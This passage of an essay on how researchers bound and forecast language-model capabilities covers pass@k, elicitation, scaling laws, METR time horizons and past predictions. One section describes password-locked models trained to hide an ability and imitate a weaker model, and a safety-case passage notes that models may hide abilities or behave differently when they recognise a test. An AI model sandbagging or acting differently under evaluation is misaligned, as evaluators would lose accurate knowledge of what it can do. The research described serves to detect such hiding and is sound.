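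A success rate far below three percent could still matter to someone who can try often. A model with a success rate of 0.01% would have a 99% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but over 10,000 attempts it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 0.01%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If a tool in the scaffold is broken while they run, all 100 may fail for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

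It also assumes that the tasks are representative. If testers try 100 different problems once each, the bound applies to the average success rate over problems of that kind. A model might solve 2% of such problems every time and never solve the rest. A random sample of 100 would miss all the solvable problems about 13% of the time, yet the model would be reliable for anyone who needed one of them solved.

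Finally, the bound holds only if the elicitation (the prompt, tools and output limit) stays the same. A new tool changes *p*, and we can't infer from the earlier failures by how much.

### Repeated attempts

The usual measure of what a model can do with several tries is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers don't know *p*, so they generate a larger number of attempts, *N*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

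pass@*k* = 1 − (ways to choose *k* of the *N* − *c* failures) / (ways to choose *k* of all *N* attempts).

If a model makes ten attempts and two are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 56 of these contain no correct attempt. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using the observed success rate of 20% in the simpler formula would give 67%. This method underestimates pass@5 on average.

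In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model can achieve through repeated attempts alone. The title refers to the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce Shakespeare.

| Model and test | Solved with one attempt | Solved with many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B on competition programming (CodeContests) | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
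| Pythia-160M on mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on repairs to real software (SWE-bench Lite) | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The programming results are more trustworthy, because a program has to pass a set of tests, which is hard to do by luck. On MATH, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt ended with the right answer. Many of those answers are small whole numbers, and Pythia-160M has about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, so a good part of its 57% is probably guesswork.

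A correct attempt is also useless to someone who cannot pick it out. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of MATH problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a separate scoring model chose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Pass@*k* therefore measures what a model can do for a user who can reliably check its answers, such as a hacker who can see whether an attack worked.

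Scores usually rise slowly with the number of attempts. The chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially, but the share of problems left unsolved across a whole test often follows a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that some problems have very low success rates and come to dominate the unsolved share as the others are solved. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), if this share falls like *n*^(−*α*), halving it takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many attempts. With *α* = 0.5, cutting the unsolved share from 20% to 10% takes four times as many attempts, and cutting it to 5% takes sixteen times as many.

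The same work allows for problems that the model will never solve, however many attempts it gets. The curve then levels off, at a height that would be close to a measured limit for that model and set-up. In a finite experiment, though, an impossible problem looks the same as one that the model solves once in a million attempts.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to predict results for up to 1,000 attempts per problem from between one and about a hundred, and checks the predictions against 10,000 attempts per problem. This is useful for estimating rare behaviour from relatively few attempts. But the problems with no observed success matter most for a claim about limits, and any such prediction for them has to assume how success rates are distributed.

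### Getting more out of the same model

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to elicitation. When testing for a dangerous capability, the company wants to estimate the score a model could reach with about as much extra prompting, training and computation as a motivated bad actor would use.

Prompting is the easiest place to start. Small details can matter, as when some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Asking a model to write out its steps often matters far more, and in Kurtulush's experiments it raised scores on mathematics problems by as much as 68 percentage points.

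Giving a model tools can change its score more than any rewording of the prompt. Shah and colleagues report that other researchers improved performance on CyberSecEval 2, a test of skills useful for cyberattacks, by up to 20 times by letting the model use tools and write a chain of thought, among other changes. If the scores are percentages, the starting score in that case was at most 5%, and a tester who stopped there would have reported that the model had almost none of these skills.

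More computation helps too, though with diminishing returns. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a model with a trillion parameters and three settings for the length of its reasoning. On the 2025 problems of the AIME competition, the model scored 64.0% on the lowest setting, using an average of about 2,400 tokens per answer. It scored 88.1% on the middle setting with about 8,100 tokens, and 91.0% on the highest with about 20,800. The last 12,700 tokens raised the score by only about three points, but they might help much more on harder problems.

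The most powerful and expensive step is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the result may not count as the same model. This doesn't matter in practice if a company publishes its model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune the model.

Testers could always try one more thing, and Shah and colleagues accept that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". A cautious developer could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but they think this would probably be excessive, and they leave the right amount as an open question. A practical upper bound therefore has to state a budget and a date. Evidence can support the claim that nobody could get a model to do a task with a month's work and the tools of 2026, but without those limits the claim becomes a prediction about everything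 people may invent later.

### Hiding an ability and finding it again

Testers normally cannot know how much ability they have missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried different methods of recovering the full performance without the password. Because they knew how well the model performed with the password, they could measure how far each method fell short.

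For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Examples from one subject also tended to unlock others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

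The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their hidden level, however many examples they received. On one task, explaining what was wrong with a faulty program, the locked models stayed far below their hidden level even with good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think the hidden ability on that task was better than the examples because they had used reinforcement learning to produce it.

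They also tried using reinforcement learning to recover abilities when nobody can supply good examples but someone can recognise a right answer. It recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining faults, but did poorly on mathematics. There, the locked model imitated a billion-parameter network that hardly ever solved a problem, so the training had few right answers to reward.

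These results show that fine-tuning detects abilities fairly well when people can demonstrate them. It is weaker at detecting abilities beyond those of the demonstrators. The locks were also artificial. In a toy experiment, small networks locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as networks locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues note that naturally hidden abilities may be further from the model's default behavior, and they did not study developers who deliberately obstruct fine-tuning.

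Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. One worked example is hardly enough to teach programming, so a model that can program after fine-tuning on one must already have had the ability. After a hundred thousand examples, nobody could be sure whether fine-tuning had uncovered the ability or taught it.

### When failure becomes evidence of inability

Failing to find an ability is stronger evidence that a model lacks it when the testers would probably have found it if it existed. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability. If their methods uncover an existing ability 90% of the time, a failed search lowers that probability to 9%. If their methods work only half the time, it lowers the probability only to 33%. Experiments with password-locked models help researchers estimate this detection rate, but only for the kinds of hidden ability they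 know how to create.

The remaining evidence must come from how the testers worked. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer would document how it tried to elicit the model's abilities, and give independent reviewers the report and transcripts of individual runs. It would also fine-tune the model on successful examples, partly to rule out that the model was hiding its ability. According to the template, this could fail if the examples don't suit the model or the training doesn't generalise. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

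Testing the component skills can strengthen the argument. If a model fails at a long task but succeeds at nearly every part of it, a slightly better scaffold may be enough for it to succeed at the whole. A model that fails at every part seems much further from succeeding. Even then, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that the model might learn the missing skills from material in its prompt. Testers can check some of this by supplying textbooks, manuals and worked examples, though this adds still more conditions to test.

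Research has not closed the gap between what testers can elicit and the most a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for efficient ways to infer whether a model has rare or suppressed capabilities that testers would struggle to bring out in a laboratory. Extrapolating pass@*k* addresses rare successes under a fixed set-up, and password-locking addresses one form of suppression, but neither can estimate what a model would do in a scaffold that nobody has thought of.

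### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

One proposal would give testers something like an upper bound. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at tasks the base model already sometimes completes, then the base model's score over many attempts would be a ceiling on what such training could achieve, and testers could measure it before the training began.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that passed an automatic check. The further-trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

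Suppose, for example, that training raises a model's success rate on problem A from 20% to 90% but lowers it on problem B from 2% to 0.1%.

| | Average over A and B, one attempt | Average over A and B, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is four times as good for an ordinary user, but it has almost stopped solving problem B. Reinforcement learning can push a model in this direction because it strengthens whatever earned a reward. A problem that the model never solves during training earns no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that, under the standard method, the model therefore learns nothing from the problems at the edge of its ability.

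Yue and colleagues also found that the base models gave a high probability to the solutions produced by the models trained with reinforcement learning. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, improved results at every number of attempts. They concluded that current reinforcement learning does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what its base model can already do.

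With hundreds of attempts, base models may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and another language model judges the reasoning correct. The trained model kept its advantage on this measure, most clearly on the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after the base model's training data was collected.

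But guessing cannot explain everything. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass the tests. They also checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The stricter measure also has a weakness, because its judge was a model of only eight billion parameters and could have graded difficult proofs incorrectly.

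When *Ring-Zero* trained a larger model for longer, the model's score over 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its score for a single attempt kept improving. The paper concludes from this that reinforcement learning first uncovers dormant abilities and then only makes them more reliable, and it calls pretraining a "rigid upper bound". But the score over 1,024 attempts may have levelled off simply because the test had few unsolved problems left.

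Tools may make more difference. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The hardest questions required two searches in sequence, for example to find the director of a film and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts per question, with up to five searches each, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions before training and 81 after, gaining five and losing one.

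That is thin evidence for a wider boundary. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three, so some change in both directions is normal. If six problems switch between solved and unsolved at random, at least five will switch in the same direction about 22% of the time. The evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation is stronger. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches for the same questions solved only 73. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator could not and failed on one that the imitator solved, a split that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The model seems to have learned more from exploring than from copying, whether or not it went beyond what the original model could do.

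In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain much of the disagreement. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, its success rate on the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it now sometimes solves a problem it almost always failed before.

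They tested this with small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and four invented algebraic systems, one of which involved adding numbers written in a cipher. The models were trained only on single operations and then tested on chains of two to five. Among the chains that a model had never solved in 128 attempts, training raised 22.6% to a success rate of at least 12.5%, and these averaged about 60%. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

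Wang and colleagues say a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling, which they test with 128 attempts. By the rule of three, 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. In their own example, a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. Yue and colleagues, who sometimes used 1,024 attempts, would probably have counted the same problem as one the base model could solve. So the two groups could agree about every success rate and still disagree about whether the ability was new.

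Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success, so making a model more reliable can give it a capability it did not have. If anything a model might ever produce counted as a capability, even their random program would have every capability.

It is still unclear whether training a model on separate skills is enough for it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately, often with more than 69% accuracy on each, usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill to chains of three to five sub-problems only if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, the model did not improve, although it could do the individual parts.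 *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on the combined tasks, which also improved the separate skills.

Perhaps the models that Wang and colleagues used had already learned during earlier training to work through several steps, and needed only better steps. If so, the results are consistent, and reinforcement learning can more easily build on a tendency to combine steps than create one.

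The base model's score over many attempts is a rough guide to what ordinary reinforcement learning will achieve with a fairly small model on mathematics or programming, but it is not an upper bound on the model's later ability. Distillation can take the model above that score, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that reinforcement learning can too if the training problems come in a suitable order.

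### When the test is at fault

Even a lower bound on a model's ability is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct could not reach 100% on a sample of 128 GSM8K problems because the answer key was wrong for one of them. The rule of three would put the model's success rate on that problem below 0.03% with great confidence, but the figure would not measure the model's ability. If 2% of a test's answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and a model that scores higher has probably memorised the key or makes the same mistakes.

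Faults in a test can also raise a model's score. A programming test may accept some programs that don't work. Each new attempt is another chance that the test will accept a faulty program, so such errors inflate pass@*k* for large *k* more than the score for one attempt.

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, also inflates scores. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions on a test and can solve half of the rest. It will score 60%, although it can solve only half of such problems without having seen the answers, so the score is no longer a lower bound on its ability. Contamination may have influenced the dispute over reinforcement learning too. A base model that has seen a solution in pretraining might reproduce it once in several hundred attempts, and its pass@*k* would then partly measure recall.

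Researchers can reduce the problem by using questions written after the training data was collected, or by generating new ones, as Wang and colleagues did with their algebraic systems. Neither precaution works for long once the questions are public. Keeping the questions secret helps for longer, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *Ring-Zero* compared eight leading models in July 2026 on that year's AIME, and seven scored between 94.6% and 98.3%. Each of the competition's 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the range is little more than one problem. On the February 2026 problems from HMMT, another American competition, the same seven models ranged from 82.6% to 96.7%.

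A saturated test can't distinguish a model that is slightly better than the test requires from one that is vastly better, because both get nearly everything right. When scores stop rising near the top, it is worth checking the last few problems by hand before concluding that the models have reached a limit.

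## Predictions of future limits and how they have fared

Test results describe existing models, so claims about what later models will be unable to do are predictions. Researchers base these predictions on trends in training and test results, on estimates of how much data and electricity will be available, or on arguments about how language models work. Some are now old enough to check.

### Scaling laws

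A model's loss in pretraining is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. The loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger models and more text. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Jared Kaplan and colleagues named this pattern "scaling laws" in 2020.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022:

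*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The term with *N* is the loss from the model being too small, and the term with *D* is the loss from having too little text. *E*, the irreducible loss, is what would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from several hundred training runs: *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would take about a hundred times as much computation and reach 1.81.

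*E* measures how unpredictable text is, and much of that unpredictability has nothing to do with ability. However well someone understands a story, they can't know whether the novelist's next sentence will begin with "She" or "The". The value of 1.69 therefore doesn't show where models will stop becoming more useful.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, and the ones that matter for a difficult skill may be rare, so a model can improve greatly at the skill while its loss barely changes. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and that a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 99%. That improvement lowers the average loss by only (ln 99)/10,000, or about 0.0005.

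The formula covers only pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training can change task scores substantially even when the computation used for pretraining stays the same. The value of *E* is also uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reanalysed Hoffmann and colleagues' data in 2024 and got 1.82. This differs from the original estimate by about as much as the whole gain from the hundredfold increase in computation.

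### Sudden abilities

Task scores are harder to predict than loss. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities that were present in larger models but not in smaller ones. They called them emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the score rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%. Steady improvement on single tokens then looks like a sudden leap. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that the team found in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give little or no credit for near misses.

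This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. Finer scoring also doesn't remove all the irregularity, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which cites a finding by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On the others, scores may jump, fall as models grow, go up and down, or show no trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) adds that realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental set-up can alter even the shape of the relation between loss and score.

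Training data seem to be a large part of the problem. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows that models trained with equal computation on different data get different scores on the same tasks. Loss predicts a model's abilities much better when the pretraining data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work from 2025 in which such models had similar abilities if their loss was the same, even when they differed in size, design or tokeniser. A developer who keeps its data fixed should therefore be able to forecast its next model's abilities better than an outsider who compares models from several companies.

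### Two broad trends

Many forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores instead of loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Using data from 1 September 2026, it found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The trend for models without such reasoning was 6 points a year.

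Epoch's trend line, fitted to 13 record-setting models up to June 2026, provides a small test of extrapolation. It predicted a record of 168 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 174, just inside the top of that range. The six points above the prediction correspond to about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

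Some of the excess may come from changes to the index, which Epoch recalculates as results come in. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but by November Epoch listed it at 169. Lee also shows that a single overall score doesn't reveal how much a model's performance varies by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

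METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it, averaging the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs a model several times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

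*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have grown from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to only about ten hours by September 2026.

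Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The November figure shows no sign of a slowdown, though 2027 is still to come.

The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend under different assumptions about human working times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. METR had warned that its earlier set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

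It is also unclear what a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. The same two years of progress look linear on the ECI and exponential in METR's hours, so neither shape can show whether the underlying ability is speeding up.

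The tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR's November update included some that needed judgment, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from the ECI with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A forecast that is accurate on the benchmark can therefore be badly wrong about other work.

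### Growth that continues and growth that flattens

Many kinds of growth follow a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling *K*. If *x* is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached, the logistic value *y* is

*y* = *x* × (1 − *y*/*K*).

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the gap is only 1%, which no measurement of time horizons could detect.

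Suppose that the horizon is now 40 hours and has been doubling every 3.6 months. The table compares unlimited growth with two possible ceilings.

| Ceiling | A year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 hours | 40 hours | 403 hours | 4,064 hours |
| 4,000 hours | 4.0 hours | 40 hours | 370 hours | 2,026 hours |
| 400 hours | 4.4 hours | 40 hours | 211 hours | 367 hours |

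A year ago the three curves were within 10% of each other, well inside the measurement uncertainty, but two years from now the highest is eleven times the lowest. METR declines to fit a logistic curve because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. METR sees no sign of a slowdown so far, but the table shows that we shouldn't expect to see one until the horizon is a substantial fraction of the ceiling. The data thus rule out a ceiling that models have already passed but provide very little evidence for or against one ten times higher.

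### Data, electricity, chips and money

Other forecasts predict when developers will run out of training text. In 2022, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI predicted that developers would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024, they estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. Leading companies rarely reveal how much text they train on, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to running out. But the ECI rose faster after September 2024 than before, so any shortage has not yet stopped progress.

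Hoffmann and colleagues' formula suggests that a shortage of text would add little to a model's loss. An infinitely large model trained once on 300 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.73, only 0.04 above the irreducible loss of 1.69. Reinforcement learning also relies less on human text, at least where a program can check the answers, but elsewhere a shortage of human examples could still be a serious obstacle.

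In August 2024, Epoch AI examined how the supply of electricity, chips and data, along with delays in communication between chips, could limit the size of training runs. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. It found that electricity was the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. Such forecasts can estimate the largest training run possible by a given date. Predicting a limit on ability would also require knowing how much ability developers will get from each unit of computation, which changes as methods improve.

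Funding for language models may run out before electricity does. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, draws a comparison with the American space programme. NASA received 0.1% of the federal budget in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and astronauts reached the Moon by the end of the 1960s. But the share soon fell by half and never recovered, and fifty years later nobody had gone back. A forecast extrapolated from 1965 would have been badly wrong, although no law of physics had changed. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, thought something similar could happen to language models if investors lost patience.

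### What people predicted

Predictions based on arguments about how machines work have a longer history. What a past prediction shows depends heavily on its exact wording.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky (attributed), 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years" | No such machine existed by 1978 |
| Hubert Dreyfus, 1972 | In a table of the programs suited to each kind of task, "None" for translation, riddles and recognising distorted patterns | Neural networks now do all three |
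| Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, 2020 | A system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning" | Later models solved their test prompts, but philosophers still dispute the thesis |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Not even "your GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered the question correctly by 2023 |
| Terence Tao, 2024 | The FrontierMath problems would "resist AIs for several years at least" | The best score rose from under 2% to 87% in about 19 months |

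In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Dreyfus was writing about programs that followed explicit rules. He argued that people learn tasks such as translation from examples and rely on a sense of the situation that nobody can fully write down. Today's networks also learn from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. The entry "None" was wrong about computers, but his criticism of the methods of 1972 has held up well.

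Bender and Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the people. The other person is then chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. They argued that the octopus could not help because it has never connected words with things. They gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help and a simple sum beginning "Three plus five equals", and it did badly on both.

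The sum soon stopped being difficult. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, got all its two-digit additions right when the prompt included examples, and any current chatbot will give sensible advice about the bear. *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, an opinion column in The Straits Times in October 2026, described language models as "far more grounded than critics expected". Bender and Koller's thesis is harder to test than their prompts. They defined meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends, which involves something outside language. Good advice about bears doesn't show that a model has grasped such a relation, but it does show that a system can pass their test without the contact with the world they thought it would need. Many current models also learn from images and the results of running code, so a thesis about systems trained only on form no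 longer covers them.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave his example on a podcast in January 2022. He reasoned that no text explains what happens to the object, so a model could not learn it from text. But a model can infer a fact from thousands of sentences that never state it. His broader view is that text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world works. That view doesn't depend on this example, and whether it is correct is still an open question.

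### FrontierMath and the proofs of 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, made his prediction when it launched in November 2024. Epoch added a harder fourth tier in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of it. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had revised the tier by then, so the first and last scores come from slightly different problems, but the revision cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points.

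FrontierMath problems have known answers, but the results of autumn 2026 concerned open problems. In September, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In early December, Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

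Proof-checking programs have confirmed all three results. The results refute any claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange solutions from their training data, unless "rearrange" is defined so broadly that it covers most of what mathematicians do. Models can now also put proofs into a form that a computer can check. Claude Fable 5.2 did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, in tests before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

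Optimists have been wrong too. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed the prediction attributed to Minsky, who later said that the magazine had misquoted him. It is clear, however, that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Both things proved possible, but decades later than Simon and Newell predicted.

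### Carlini's challenge

Until about 2021, Carlini himself thought that training on next-token prediction would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. In his 2025 essay, he compares the search for a limit with trying to reach the Moon by building taller towers. Physics explains why a tower will never reach the Moon, but nobody has found a comparable law for language models. Instead, people proposed limits and revised them as models passed them.

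He therefore asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to "pre-commit now to a specific line" and to say in advance what would change their mind. His candidates included that LLMs can't learn a new board game from its rules, can't produce anything better than their training data, or can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. He considered all of these partly refuted already. The last barrier he could think of was that LLMs can't generate new knowledge, though he doubted that anyone could state it precisely. On any ordinary reading, the proofs of 2026 are new knowledge.

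Carlini expected language models to run into a fundamental limit eventually, though he had "no earthly idea" what it would be. He thought that anyone who claims a machine will be able to do everything has to support that claim, but also that once a trend has held across six orders of magnitude, anyone who predicts it will stop has to explain why.

Asking both sides for probabilities is probably more useful than deciding who bears the burden of proof. The absence of a known law supports neither the prediction that scaling will continue for three years nor the prediction that it will stop within three years. If forecasters give dated probabilities, others can count how often each is right. Carlini himself gave a 70% chance that within a year or two models would solve any set of simple tasks that a sceptic was confident they could not solve.

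### Why lists of refuted claims mislead

Lists of things that AI supposedly could never do are popular, and nearly every item on them has turned out to be wrong. This is partly because one success can refute a claim that LLMs will "never" do something, while repeated failures can't prove it. Suppose sceptics make 100 such claims, of which 60 are true and 40 are refuted within ten years. A list of the settled claims will then contain 40 refutations and no confirmations, even though most of the 100 claims were true.

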